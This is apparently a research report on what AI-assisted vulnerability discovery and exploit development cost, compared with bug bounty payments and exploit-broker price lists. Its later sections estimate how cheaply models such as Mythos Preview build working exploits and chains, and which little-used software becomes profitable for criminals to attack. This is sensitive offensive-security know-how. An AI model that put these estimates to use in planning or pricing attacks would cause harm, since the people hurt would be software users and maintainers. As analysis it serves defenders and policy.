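FuzzingBrain (2026), a vulnerability research project, does not report its costs. It generated 472 harnesses for the Chromium browser and its components and reported 30 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 16 of which the developers had acknowledged. It also audited 586 existing OSS-Fuzz harnesses and submitted 53 repairs. FuzzingBrain found a 25-year-old flaw in OpenSSL just by repairing a broken harness. CERT Polska's system, which uses a model to write harnesses and sort crashes, found vulnerabilities in Oracle's VirtualBox and in ModSecurity, a firewall for websites. CERT Polska still calls the system a proof of concept and restricts the model to a fixed procedure.

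SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* reports what one researcher spent on each method while looking for cases where a compiler translates source code into a working program incorrectly. Using Claude Opus 4.7 to write fuzzers cost about $1,000 over a few days. Having many agents read the code cost more than $10,000 in a few hours, and the bugs they found were less severe on average. The researcher still thought the reading was worthwhile because it found kinds of bugs that fuzzing would probably miss. These were correctness bugs rather than vulnerabilities, but the tenfold difference in cost suggests trying a fuzzer first where one can work.

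| | Conventional fuzzing | AI reading code | AI building a fuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Weeks of expert work | A container and a short prompt | About a day for zlib |
| Flaws within reach | Mostly memory errors and other crashes | Also mistakes in logic and permissions | Mostly crashes, but in more of the code |
| Evidence | An input that crashes the program | An argument, until someone reproduces the flaw | A crashing input, if the harness is sound |
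| Cost of searching again | Processor time | Tokens | Mostly processor time |

Fuzzing is becoming less limited to bugs that crash the program. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes CODE-AUGUR, a 2026 system in which a model writes rules the program should always obey and a fuzzer searches for inputs that break them. A logic error can then cause a visible failure even if the program would otherwise have kept running.

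### Diminishing returns in AI searches

The formula for S(n) would also describe an AI search if n were the number of runs and p_i the chance that a run finds flaw i. If those chances are as unequal as a fuzzer's, the cost of each new finding should rise in much the same way. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) applies a similar declining curve to people hunting for bugs, so the pattern doesn't seem to require random inputs.

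There is little evidence that AI follows the same pattern as fuzzing. AISI found that each doubling of the token limit adds about the same number of percentage points to the score, which fits the pattern, but its tests used set tasks. Mythos Preview also found only one minor flaw in curl after other AI tools had searched it. Two other results count against the pattern. AISLE found twelve more flaws in OpenSSL after finding three in its autumn 2025 release, and depthfirst found 21 in FFmpeg after two earlier AI searches.

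The law applies only to repeated searches with the same tool, so those later successes are consistent with it. A better model or scaffold may easily find flaws that the old one rarely found. Likewise, a new fuzzing harness can find bugs that another year of fuzzing with the old one would have missed.

If the law holds for AI, an average cost per finding is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the campaign. Suppose the thousand runs on OpenBSD produced 36 findings and the number grew with the logarithm of the runs. Each doubling of the runs would have added about 3.6 findings, so the last 500 runs would have cost $10,000 for 3.6 findings. That is nearly $2,800 each, compared with an average of $556 for the whole campaign. Anthropic could check whether findings grew this way by counting the distinct findings in its records after 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 runs.

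## How does the cost compare with bug bounty payments?

In 2024 Google paid 137 outside researchers $3.4 million for 337 valid reports of security bugs in its Chrome browser, or about $10,000 per report (Google, 2025). depthfirst's agent found flaws in FFmpeg for $48 each. But a bounty doesn't measure the cost of finding a bug, because the person who collects it may have spent far more or far less on the search.

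### What a programme pays for

According to its *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*, Google pays only for the first actionable report of a flaw it didn't already know about. "Actionable" means the report contains enough evidence, such as a small test file, for Google's staff to reproduce the problem. Even the first reporter gets nothing if Google's own fuzzers find the flaw within 48 hours of the report, or if the faulty code is less than 48 hours old. A report that describes a possible bug without demonstrating it earns little or nothing.

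Once the flaw is fixed, a panel sets the payment based on the harm the flaw could have done and the quality of the report, not the hours or tokens used to find it. Intel's *bug bounty program* listed similar criteria for its awards of $500 to $100,000. Pesoli and colleagues point out that these programmes pay for disclosure and usable evidence.

Bounty hunters bear the cost of leads that earn nothing. Suppose a hunter spends 20 hours on each of five leads. Two turn out to be harmless, one is a duplicate, one is outside the programme's scope, and the fifth earns $3,000. The hunter spent only 20 hours on the bug that paid, but 100 hours in total to find it. At $100 an hour, that is $10,000, over three times the bounty. Another hunter might find a similar bug with $5 of fuzzing and collect the same $3,000.

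### Bounties against salaries in 2013

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) gives an early estimate of the cost per vulnerability. Over about three years, Google paid roughly $580,000 in 501 bounties for Chrome, or $1,158 each, and Mozilla paid $570,000 in 190 bounties for Firefox, or $3,000 each. Finifter and colleagues concluded that both programmes compared well with hiring full-time security researchers.

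SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts* reports that the Chrome programme cost $485 a day and the Firefox one $658, compared with around $500 for one developer on a browser team, assuming a $100,000 salary and 50% overhead. For flaws in Chrome's stable releases, Google paid 371 bounties, while its most productive in-house researcher found 263 flaws.

Those 371 bounties cost about $400,000, or $1,080 each. If the in-house researcher cost $150,000 a year over the same three years, each of the 263 flaws cost about $1,710. An ordinary employee would presumably have found fewer, at a higher cost each. But the $1,080 doesn't include the time Google's staff spent checking outsiders' reports. Pesoli and colleagues estimated that checking cost $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability in the later Firefox search, and a similar cost here could erase most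 or all of the $630 difference.

The bounties were also cheap because hunters earned little. Finifter and colleagues found that hunting typically didn't pay as well as a full-time job and that most recipients had received only one reward. So although $1,158 is a good estimate of what Google paid for a Chrome flaw, it probably understates what people spent finding one.

The average Chrome bounty in 2024 was almost nine times the 2013 figure, even though fuzzing had become cheaper and more widespread. Anyone using bounties to track the cost of discovery would have concluded that it was rising steeply. Google was paying more partly because it wanted deeper research, which was the reason it gave for revising Chrome's rewards in August 2024.

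Google paid more than 700 researchers about $17 million across all its bug bounty programmes in 2025, over 40% more than the year before, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. At four invitation-only hacking events that year, its average payment ranged from about $4,900 to $12,300 per report filed, with the highest average at the event for flaws in its cloud services.

### What agents earned on BountyBench

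*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares token costs directly with bounties. It recreates 25 real open-source systems containing 40 flaws that had already earned hunters bounties of $10 to $30,485. Each flaw has three tasks for an AI agent. In Detect, the agent gets the code and a running copy of the system and must find a flaw and write an exploit for it. In Exploit, it also gets a description of the flaw. In Patch, it must fix the described flaw without breaking the program.

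Detect is hard to score because an agent may find a different flaw from the one the testers had in mind. Zhang and colleagues ran each submitted exploit on the original system and then on copies that each had one known flaw fixed. If the exploit worked on the original but failed on a copy, the agent had found the flaw fixed in that copy.

The researchers tested eight agents and gave each up to three attempts per task. Some agents used the coding tools Codex CLI, from OpenAI, and Claude Code, from Anthropic. The others used a simple scaffold the researchers wrote.

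| Agent | Flaws found, of 40 | Value in bounties | Token cost | Bounties per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, o3-high | 5 | $3,720 | $123 | $30 |
| Codex CLI, o4-mini | 2 | $2,400 | $70 | $34 |
| Custom, Gemini 2.5 | 1 | $1,080 | $66 | $16 |
| Claude Code | 2 | $1,350 | $185 | $7 |
| Custom, Claude 3.7 | 2 | $1,025 | $203 | $5 |
| Custom, DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | $125 | $115 | $1 |
| Custom, GPT-4.1 | 0 | $0 | $44 | $0 |
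| Custom, o3-high | 0 | $0 | $368 | $0 |

The last column depends on whether the token costs are for one task or all 40. Zhang and colleagues label them "per task", which could mean either. If $123 were the cost of a single task, the best agent would have spent $4,920 on all 40 to earn $3,720. The costs are almost certainly totals, because the custom agents' token limits were too low for them to spend such amounts on one task.

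On that reading, six of the eight agents found flaws worth more in bounties than they spent on tokens, even though these 2025 models each missed at least 35 of the 40 flaws. The best agent spent about $25 per flaw found. It ran o3-high, which earned nothing in the custom scaffold at three times the cost, so the scaffold may have mattered a great deal. But the agents found so few flaws that one lucky find changes the ranking; all of Gemini's earnings, for example, came from one flaw.

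No agent could have collected this money, because hunters had already reported the flaws and a real programme would have rejected the agents' reports as duplicates. The eight agents found flaws worth $9,700 in total, but that sum counts a bounty again each time another agent found the same flaw. Flaws made public before the models' training ended account for $1,780 of the total, and the models may have seen descriptions of them. The researchers also chose systems with flaws that somebody was willing to pay for, whereas a hunter also has to spend money searching systems that have none.

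When Zhang and colleagues told the agents which type of weakness to look for, the total rose from $9,700 to $18,705. They suggest that a hunter could get a similar benefit by trying the types one after another, since the standard list has fewer than 1,000. That looks unprofitable at 2025 prices. The 40 flaws covered 27 types, and the eight agents' Detect runs cost $1,174 altogether. If a run with a hint costs as much as one without, trying all 27 types would have cost about $31,700, which is more than the $18,705 total.

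The agents did much better at Patch. Codex CLI with o4-mini fixed 90% of the flaws, worth $14,422 in bounties, for $21 in tokens. The agent was told what was wrong, so the $21 is a poor measure of the cost of finding a vulnerability.

### When an automated hunter makes money

Let B be the average bounty, a the share of submitted reports that earn one, g the search cost per submitted report with failed runs included, and v the cost of checking a report and writing it up. The expected profit per report is:

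a × B − (g + v)

The hunter makes money if a is greater than (g + v) / B. The table gives this break-even share for three levels of cost. The lowest is roughly what David and Gervais spent on tokens per reported flaw, with no human checking. The other two are the low and high ends of Pesoli and colleagues' cost range for searching and checking in the Firefox campaign.

| Cost per report | Break-even share, $5,000 bounty | Break-even share, $500 bounty |
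|---|---|---|
| $2, unchecked | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| $95 | 1.9% | 19% |
| $679 | 13.6% | None, since every report loses money |

Mozilla accepted 19.6% of the Firefox reports as vulnerabilities. A hunter with that record would make a good profit at $5,000 per bounty under either cost estimate. At $500, they would barely break even under the low estimate and lose a lot of money under the high one. Cutting bounties from $5,000 to $500 can therefore drive out careful hunters who pay to check their findings.

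Sending unchecked reports can be profitable even if very few are valid. At $2 per report, a hunter breaks even on a $500 bounty if one report in 250 is valid. If the programme spends $50 checking each report, it spends $12,500 in staff time to award that one bounty. A $20 deposit, lost when a report is invalid, would raise the share of valid reports needed to break even from 0.4% to 4.2%. *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap*, by the cryptographic software auditor zkSecurity, recommends a similar measure and faster AI-assisted triage. A deposit would also put off some honest beginners.

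A hunter's chance of being paid also depends on how many other people are searching, because duplicate reports earn nothing. If ten hunters each spend $50 and find the same flaw, one earns $500 and the other nine earn nothing. Together they have spent as much as the programme paid. If the cost of a search then falls to $25, twenty hunters can take part before they lose money on average, and nineteen of them will send duplicates. The bounty and the total spent per paid finding stay the same. This is an extreme case, because real hunters don't all find the same flaws or work only for money, but it suggests that when finding flaws gets cheaper, the share of duplicates may change well before the bounty does.

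### What programmes changed in 2026

Mozilla reported such an increase in duplicates in March. According to its *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026), some researchers had also been racing Mozilla's internal tools to report the same bugs. Mozilla gave its own automated tools seven days to find a flaw before an outsider could earn a reward for it. It also began requiring a simple, reproducible test case for every bounty, and limited its highest reward to attacks that take over the browser's main process, which runs outside the restricted "sandbox" that contains most other parts of the browser.

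Google changed its bug bounty payments in April. The table compares the old amounts with the new ones, which come from SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. Titan M is the security chip in Google's Pixel phones. A zero-click attack needs no action from the phone's owner, and an attack with persistence survives a restart.

| Flaw or attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memory error in Chrome | Up to ten times as much for some bugs | $500, plus more if attackers can reach and exploit it |
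| Full chain of exploits against Chrome | Up to $250,000 | Up to $250,000 |
| Zero-click attack on Titan M, with persistence | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| Zero-click attack on Titan M, without persistence | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| Stealing data from the secure chip | $250,000 | $375,000 |

Google said it was prioritizing Android flaws that AI tools have more trouble finding. It also expected its total payments for 2026 to exceed the 2025 record, despite smaller individual rewards. The average bounty would then fall while total spending and the number of paid findings rose.

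Other programmes stopped or paused payments. The maintainers of curl ended their bounty in January after receiving many poor AI-written reports. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people who find flaws in widely used open-source software, paused payouts in the spring, citing an increase in discoveries from AI-assisted research (Slashdot, *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*). Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, stopped paying in May, and heise online's *Due to AI* describes it as the latest of several projects to do so because of the number of reports. In July GitHub instead split its bounty into a public and a private programme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

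Intel's bounties of up to $100,000 appeared to end in September. Downing (2026), in *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw*, notes that the company gave no reason. Too many AI reports would be a plausible reason for the suspension, but Westphal (2026), in *Intel hat Belohnungsprogramm für Fund von Sicherheitslücken offenbar eingefroren*, calls this speculation.

On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme, which had paid rewards of $100 to $31,337. Google said automated submissions had risen sharply, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). It plans to redesign this part of the programme and has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Meanwhile, it is sending researchers to its other programmes, including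 one that pays for security improvements to open-source code (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

OpenAI, by contrast, raised its payouts in November and added bonuses, with up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

### What a lower bounty can tell an analyst

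A bug bounty programme may pay less because flaws have become cheap to find, because most reports are worthless, or because its staff already have more real flaws than they can fix. Only the first reason is direct evidence of what AI can do, and we can't tell which reason applies from the bounty amount alone.

Google's April changes are the best evidence that finding bugs is now cheap. Google cut its payments for ordinary Chrome bugs and raised them for the hardest attacks on Android. If AI had only produced more worthless reports, Google could have tightened its evidence rules and left its payments alone. Mozilla's duplicate reports also suggest that discovery is cheap, since several people can report the same real flaw only if several people can find it. However, Google made its cut partly because its own tools could now explain a bug and suggest a fix, so it no longer needed to pay outsiders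 for long write-ups.

The October suspension is evidence of poor reports. We can't tell from it whether AI has become much better at finding flaws in Google's open-source code or only better at writing convincing reports of flaws that don't exist. The invalid reports were cheap to produce, but the cost per validated finding may not have fallen.

The Internet Bug Bounty most likely paused because of a full queue. One Slashdot commenter argued that bounties exist to pay for the work of finding flaws, so a programme should stop paying once that work costs almost nothing and nobody has time to fix the results. The researcher Jakub Ciolek, whom Blizine quotes, wants programmes to keep paying, but for verifying that a flaw matters and helping to fix it. If they do, bounties will include the cost of repair and become even less comparable with the cost of a search. zkSecurity objects to closing programmes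 because that removes a way to report real flaws that other defences missed.

Analysts could distinguish these causes if programmes published four numbers each month: valid distinct findings, duplicates, invalid reports and total payments. Cheaper discovery should increase both valid findings and duplicates, while a surge in poor reports would increase only the number of invalid ones. If valid findings keep rising while payments stop, the likely cause is a full queue or a lack of money. Google publishes some of these totals, but only once a year, which is not often enough to track how quickly things are changing.

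The bounties themselves change even less often. Google made major revisions to Chrome's rewards in August 2024 and April 2026, twenty months apart, with smaller adjustments in between. In Xint's test, the cost of finding one V8 flaw fell tenfold in about two months.

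## How does the cost compare with what exploit brokers pay?

The exploit broker Crowdfense offers up to about $7 million for an iPhone attack, which is about 14,000 times the roughly $500 per finding that Anthropic spent on OpenBSD. The gap can be this large because Crowdfense wants a finished attack that works reliably, and it also pays the seller to tell nobody else.

### What a broker buys

Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, distinguishes four things with different prices: a defect, a primitive, a chain and access. A defect is the flaw itself. A primitive is one forbidden action that the flaw makes possible, such as reading protected memory. A chain joins several primitives into a complete attack. Access is what the final customer wants, such as the ability to read a particular person's messages for months. Phones and browsers have several layers of protection, so a chain often needs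 a separate flaw for each layer.

Brokers pay the most for exploit chains, and they expect them to be reliable. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker may get only one attempt. An attack that crashes a phone half the time could alert the target and reveal the flaw.

The chain also has to stay secret. Brokers don't notify the software's maker, and ForkLog attributes their high prices to that exclusivity. Some contracts spread the payment out, which protects the buyer if the flaw becomes public. In 2013 the Italian spyware company Hacking Team agreed to pay $45,000 for an attack on Adobe Flash, half at first and the rest in two monthly instalments. That figure comes from *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), which AI agents compiled from news reports, court records and leaks, so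 its numbers still need checking.

Customers generally can't inspect an exploit before they pay for it, according to *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026) by d'Antoine, who runs Margin Research, a security firm in this market. Sellers with a record of delivering can therefore charge far more than strangers. In April 2026 an anonymous seller advertised a complete iPhone exploit chain for $17,000, or $900 to $3,000 without exclusivity (reproduced in Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS*, 2026). If the chain had worked as described, the buyer could have resold it to Crowdfense for 300 to 400 times the $17,000 price, so it was probably fake or badly overstated.

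### The published price lists

TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* reproduces Crowdfense's 2024 price list. TrendAI consulted the list on 4 April 2026, three days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

| Product | What the exploit must do | Advertised price |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | Take over the phone with no action by its owner | $5–7 million |
| Android phone | The same | $5 million |
| Chrome on a desktop computer | Get from a web page to control of the computer | $1.5 million |
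| WordPress | Run the attacker's code on the server | $500,000 |
| Firefox on a desktop computer | Get from a web page to control of the computer | $300,000 |
| Linux | Give an ordinary user full control of the machine | $100,000 |
| Cisco or Fortinet network equipment | Run the attacker's code on the device | $100,000 |
| D-Link or Netgear router | The same | $50,000 |

Top prices had been rising for years. Reisinger (2016) reports in *How to Make $1.5 Million Hacking the iPhone and iPad* that the broker Zerodium tripled its iPhone offer from $500,000 to $1.5 million in 2016. Crowdfense's 2024 offer of $7 million represents an increase of about 21% a year from that price, though the two brokers may not have been asking for the same thing.

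Newer price lists are scarce. Zerodium appears to have closed in early 2025, according to SecurityWeek. That March, the Russian broker Operation Zero offered up to $4 million for an attack on the messaging service Telegram, and in August TechCrunch reported that a new startup was offering $20 million for tools that could hack any smartphone. ForkLog found Crowdfense's $7 million and $5 million offers still open in the first half of 2026.

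### What an advertised price proves

An advertised price is the most a broker says it will pay. If an offer of $7 million for an exploit chain stays open for a year and nobody accepts it, everyone able to build the chain either expects it to cost more than that or has a better use for it. If somebody accepts, at least one team was willing to sell a chain for $7 million and probably built it for less. The public seldom learns whether anyone accepted, so the $7 million could be either a lower or an upper limit on the cost.

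Exploit brokers also use their offers as advertising. In 2023 Operation Zero raised its top offer for phone exploit chains from $200,000 to $20 million, citing high demand (SecurityWeek), although phones had not become a hundred times harder to attack.

One of the few sales on record became public through a prosecution. The broker Operation Zero bought eight zero-day exploits from an executive at a US defence contractor. The executive went to prison, and the US sanctioned the broker in February 2026 (SecurityWeek). The AI-assembled compilation lists the payment as $1.3 million, or about $162,000 per exploit, and contrasts it with the $20 million offer. That comparison is unfair because the $20 million was for a complete phone chain, and the eight exploits may have been for cheaper products. The exploits were also stolen, so the seller needed a discreet buyer, which left little room to bargain.

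### Price as a measure of security

The idea of measuring security in dollars is much older than AI searches. In 2002 Stuart Schechter, then a doctoral student at Harvard, proposed the "cost to break", which is the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in a system. The measure uses the lowest cost because an attacker will take the cheapest route available. If one team can find a new way in for $10,000, it makes no difference that another team would need $1 million.

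Schechter proposed finding the cost to break a product by offering a reward that starts low and rises until somebody claims it. Suppose a software maker starts at $1,000 and adds $1,000 a day. If someone reports a flaw on day 40, the cost to break was probably around $40,000 or less. The maker fixes the flaw and starts again at $1,000. If the next report comes on day 60 of the new round, the product seems to have become harder to break, and a customer can compare it with a rival product whose reward never gets past $5,000.

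Andy Ozment recast the scheme as an auction in 2004 and used auction theory to make it more efficient and harder to manipulate. Rainer Böhme (not the Böhme of the fuzzing study) suggested a market where people trade contracts rather than the flaws themselves. Each contract would pay, say, $100 if someone breaks a named product by a certain date. A price of $30 would mean traders put the chance of a break at about 30%.

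Real exploit markets don't work nearly as well as these designs. They have few buyers, so a price may depend on which one the seller reaches. The compilation cites the researcher Charlie Miller's sale of a Linux exploit. One US government agency offered him $10,000, and another offered $80,000 on condition that the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux. Miller eventually sold it for $50,000. The two offers differed by a factor of eight, so a measure of Linux's security based on one price could have been wrong by that much.

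Prices also reflect how much buyers want to get into a product. Crowdfense lists Chrome exploits at five times the price of Firefox exploits. Part of that gap may be because Chrome is harder to break, but Chrome also has many more users, so an attack on it reaches more targets. TrendAI argues that exploits for network equipment are cheap for what they deliver, since attackers have used a single one against hundreds of organizations. If so, the $100,000 price is a poor guide to the damage such an exploit can do.

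Brokers also pay for secrecy. TrendAI compares Crowdfense's prices with the prizes at Pwn2Own, its hacking contest, where the product's maker learns of each flaw and fixes it. A phone exploit chain earns $150,000 to $250,000 at the contest, and Crowdfense offers 20 to 40 times as much. The contest's easier requirements must explain part of the gap, but a large part is probably the price of keeping the flaw unfixed. Schechter's measure was meant to capture how hard a product is to break, and secrecy can raise the price without making the product harder to break.

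AI searches can be used to estimate a system's cost to break without relying on exploit prices. If a campaign at public token prices finds a new exploitable flaw for $20,000, the cost to break was at most roughly that, because somebody else might have found one for less. If crashing a machine counts as breaking it, the OpenBSD campaign put that system's cost to break below about $20,000 in the spring of 2026. The estimate applies only to the software before the fix, and it has to use the cost per *exploitable* finding because attackers can't use other flaws to break the system.

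### What it costs to turn a finding into an exploit

The clearest figures come from Firefox. Pesoli and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 produced only two crude exploits in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total, or about $2,000 per exploit. The test imitated only part of the browser and left out the sandbox and other protections that would have stopped both attacks.

When Carlini and colleagues repeated the test with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times and got partial control in 29 other attempts. They did not publish the cost. Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token as the earlier model, so if it made as many attempts and used as many tokens, the total would be $20,000, or about $110 per success. The cost of a crude exploit would then have fallen about 18-fold between the two models, despite the higher price per token.

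The whole Firefox search had produced only 112 distinct reports, so many of the 181 exploits must use the same flaws, and a broker would not count them as 181 separate products. The next version of Firefox had already fixed all of those flaws, and an attacker would still have needed a way out of the browser's sandbox.

The comparison with the price list is closer for Linux. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws, and it picked 40 that looked exploitable. It wrote exploits for more than half of those 40, each giving an ordinary user full control. One exploit cost under $1,000 and took half a day; another cost under $2,000 and took less than a day. Crowdfense offers $100,000 for a Linux exploit with the same effect.

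The 50-fold to 100-fold gap overstates the profit. Linux's developers had fixed these flaws more than a year earlier, and the two exploits needed a permission that is switched off on most well-secured machines. The researchers also picked them as the best examples, so the average cost per success could be higher. Anthropic's staff spent several days checking and writing up the results. Three days of one expert's time at $100 to $250 an hour would cost $2,400 to $6,000, about as much as the tokens or more. But the model also built nearly a dozen Linux exploits by combining two to four vulnerabilities it had found itself, and most of those had no fix or only a very recent one. For this type of exploit, AI seems to have brought the production cost well below the advertised price.

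Other tests support the same conclusion. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview took full control of Chrome's V8 engine using 21 of 41 known flaws, while no other model in the standard test did so with any. For one flaw, it wrote an exploit that worked nearly every time, whereas the public ones had worked only some of the time, and buyers pay for that reliability. However, the model was given each flaw and its fix, and controlling V8 means controlling roughly one browser tab, not the whole computer. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes later tests on newly disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows, where work that had taken weeks took hours.

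Anthropic has also built an exploit chain that runs from a web page to the core of an operating system. Carlini and colleagues started with a browser exploit that Mythos Preview had built on its own, then worked with the model to add a sandbox escape and an attack on the operating system. Crowdfense prices that kind of chain at $1.5 million when the target is Chrome. Anthropic did not name the browser or give the project's cost, and that cost would be more useful here than more figures for single findings.

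### How $500 and $5 million fit together

An exploit chain can be expensive even when each finding is cheap. As a made-up example, suppose a finding costs $500 and one in a hundred is good enough to use in a chain, so each usable flaw costs $50,000. The chain needs four of them. Three engineers each spend 1,000 hours, at $200 an hour, joining the pieces and making the attack reliable. Only one such project in three succeeds, so each working chain costs as much as three attempts.

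| | Starting costs | Findings 100 times cheaper | Engineering also 10 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four usable flaws | $200,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Engineering | $600,000 | $600,000 | $60,000 |
| One attempt | $800,000 | $602,000 | $62,000 |
| One working chain | $2.4 million | $1.8 million | $186,000 |

Cutting the cost of finding flaws by 99% lowers the cost of the chain by only 25%. Cheaper engineering then lowers the remaining cost by 90%. If real chains resemble this one, an analyst who wants to know whether AI threatens phones should focus more on the cost of building exploits than on the cost of finding flaws.

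At the starting costs, a team that sells its chain for $5 million makes $2.6 million. The buyer may also profit by selling access to phones. According to a leaked 2016 price list cited in the compilation, the spyware company NSO Group charged a customer $500,000 for installation and $650,000 for access to ten phones. Seven customers at those prices would more than cover a $7 million chain.

### Will prices collapse or split?

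Pesoli and colleagues predict that unchecked reports will become cheap, that defenders will pay a premium for validated findings that come with tests and a fix, and that reliable exploit chains will remain a separate, expensive product. They argue that buyers of chains pay for stealth, exclusivity and good timing, which a cheaper search doesn't provide.

In April 2026, Google lowered its bounties for ordinary bugs and raised them for the hardest attacks, which fits this prediction well. But Google is a defender, and the prediction about chains concerns brokers. Crowdfense, a broker, had not lowered its top prices by early 2026. This is weak support at best, because its price list predates Mythos Preview and a broker has little reason to revise an offer that nobody is accepting.

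Criminal forums provide some evidence about the cheaper end of the market. Antipov (2026), in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*, reports on a study by the Russian security company BI.ZONE of exploits advertised there from January to October 2026. Microsoft products accounted for 32% of the offers and WordPress for 15%. Nearly all the WordPress offers were for plugins, in which TrendAI's researchers had found zero-days for about $20 each. Only one was for WordPress itself, for which Crowdfense lists $500,000. The market seems split between common plugin exploits and rare exploits for WordPress itself, but it may have been split this way before AI, and BI.ZONE could not confirm that the exploits worked.

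In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months, and that exploit development would then need much less expertise and become increasingly commoditized. The Linux and V8 results make this plausible for single exploits. There is no published cost for a complete phone chain, so the prediction is still untested for those.

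d'Antoine raises a different possibility. AI developers train and test their models on the most popular products, so a zero-day in one of those products may not stay secret for long. d'Antoine calls such an exploit a "half-day": it still works, but a buyer has to assume that someone else will soon find the same flaw. The most expensive items on the price lists are for exactly these products, so prices could fall at the top without anyone having made chains cheaper to build. Suppose access to a target is worth $10,000 a day. A chain that lasts 500 days is worth $5 million, and one that lasts 50 days is worth $500,000. A customer who needs access for all 500 days would have to buy ten of the short-lived chains, so the price of each could fall by 90% while total spending stayed the same.

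| What happens to prices | What it could mean about AI |
|---|---|
| Simple exploits get cheaper, phone chains don't | AI has cut the cost of finding flaws and writing single exploits, but complete chains are still hard to build or buyers are paying mainly for secrecy |
| Everything gets cheaper | AI can build complete chains, or chains stop working too soon to be worth much |
| Phone chains get more expensive | Defenders are using AI to remove flaws faster than attackers can find new ones, or there are simply more buyers |

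The second outcome would be the hardest to interpret, because it could mean either that AI had made chains cheap to build, so many more people could attack phones, or that chains had lost value because defenders kept fixing the flaws, so phones would be safer. Price lists alone can't distinguish these cases. Sales figures could help, because cheaper chains would lead to more sales at each price, while a loss of value would leave sellers with chains that nobody wants at the old price. But brokers publish neither sales nor unsold stock. The $100,000 offer for Linux is probably the first to watch, because AI can already produce that kind of exploit for a few thousand dollars. If that price holds for another year while capable models spread, either buyers are paying for something other than the work of building the exploit or the list no longer reflects the market.

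## What do attackers do as the cost falls?

A criminal who has a working exploit can use it directly instead of selling it to a broker. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, describe when that pays with a simple formula:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding and exploiting the flaw

The attacker's profit per victim is the money taken from each victim minus the expense of collecting it. Dividing the cost of the attack by that profit gives the number of victims needed to break even. If the profit is $2 per victim, an attack that costs $100,000 needs 50,000 victims, and one that costs $200 needs 100.

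| Cost of finding and exploiting the flaw | Victims needed at $2 each | Victims needed at 30 cents each |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 50,000 | 333,333 |
| $1,000 | 500 | 3,333 |
| $200 | 100 | 667 |

The 30-cent column is probably closer to what the researchers had in mind, since they estimate that a $1,000 attack needs at least several thousand users to make a profit. Attackers also reach only some of a program's users. If they reach one in ten, they need a program with at least 1,000 users to get 100 victims.

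### Software that was too obscure to attack

A person has to learn how a program works before finding flaws in it, whether it has a thousand users or a million. A program with 10,000 users is usually easier to break than one with 10 million, because fewer people have tested it, but it isn't a thousand times easier. Attacking little-used software therefore takes more work per user, which has protected it even when it was full of flaws. The made-up example below assumes that attackers take $2 from one user in ten.

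| | 10 million users | 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Takings | $2,000,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost of the attack | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Profit | $1,900,000 | –$8,000 |
| Cost after a 99% fall | $1,000 | $100 |
| Profit after the fall | $1,999,000 | $1,900 |

The fall in cost raises the profit from attacking the popular program by about 5%, but that program was already worth attacking. It also makes the obscure program profitable to attack, when before it would have lost the attacker money, and there are a great many obscure programs.

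Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested the idea on 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the code of all 200 for $270 and flagged 54 as vulnerable. The researchers checked those by hand and confirmed 19, three of them with high-severity flaws. One extension fetched settings from a web address whose registration had expired, so anyone who bought the address could have changed the pages its users saw. The researchers wrote to the developers, but only one replied and fixed the problem.

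The tokens cost $90 per high-severity flaw, which an attacker would recover from 45 victims at $2 each. The researchers still thought such attacks were not yet worthwhile, noting that companies with millions of users pay an average bounty of only $501 for similar flaws. The $90 also excludes human work. Checking the 54 reports at $50 each adds $2,700, which raises the cost to $990 per high-severity flaw. An attacker would then need 495 victims to recover the cost, at least half the users of any of these extensions. The model also couldn't yet write the exploits.

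Both obstacles have since shrunk. In 2026, TrendAI's group found flaws in WordPress plugins for about $20 each, plus perhaps $50 to $250 for checking. An attacker who makes $2 per victim would need 35 to 135 victims to cover that cost. Attackers can also probably do less checking than defenders. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues note that if 10% of attempted exploits fail because the model imagined the flaw, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value.

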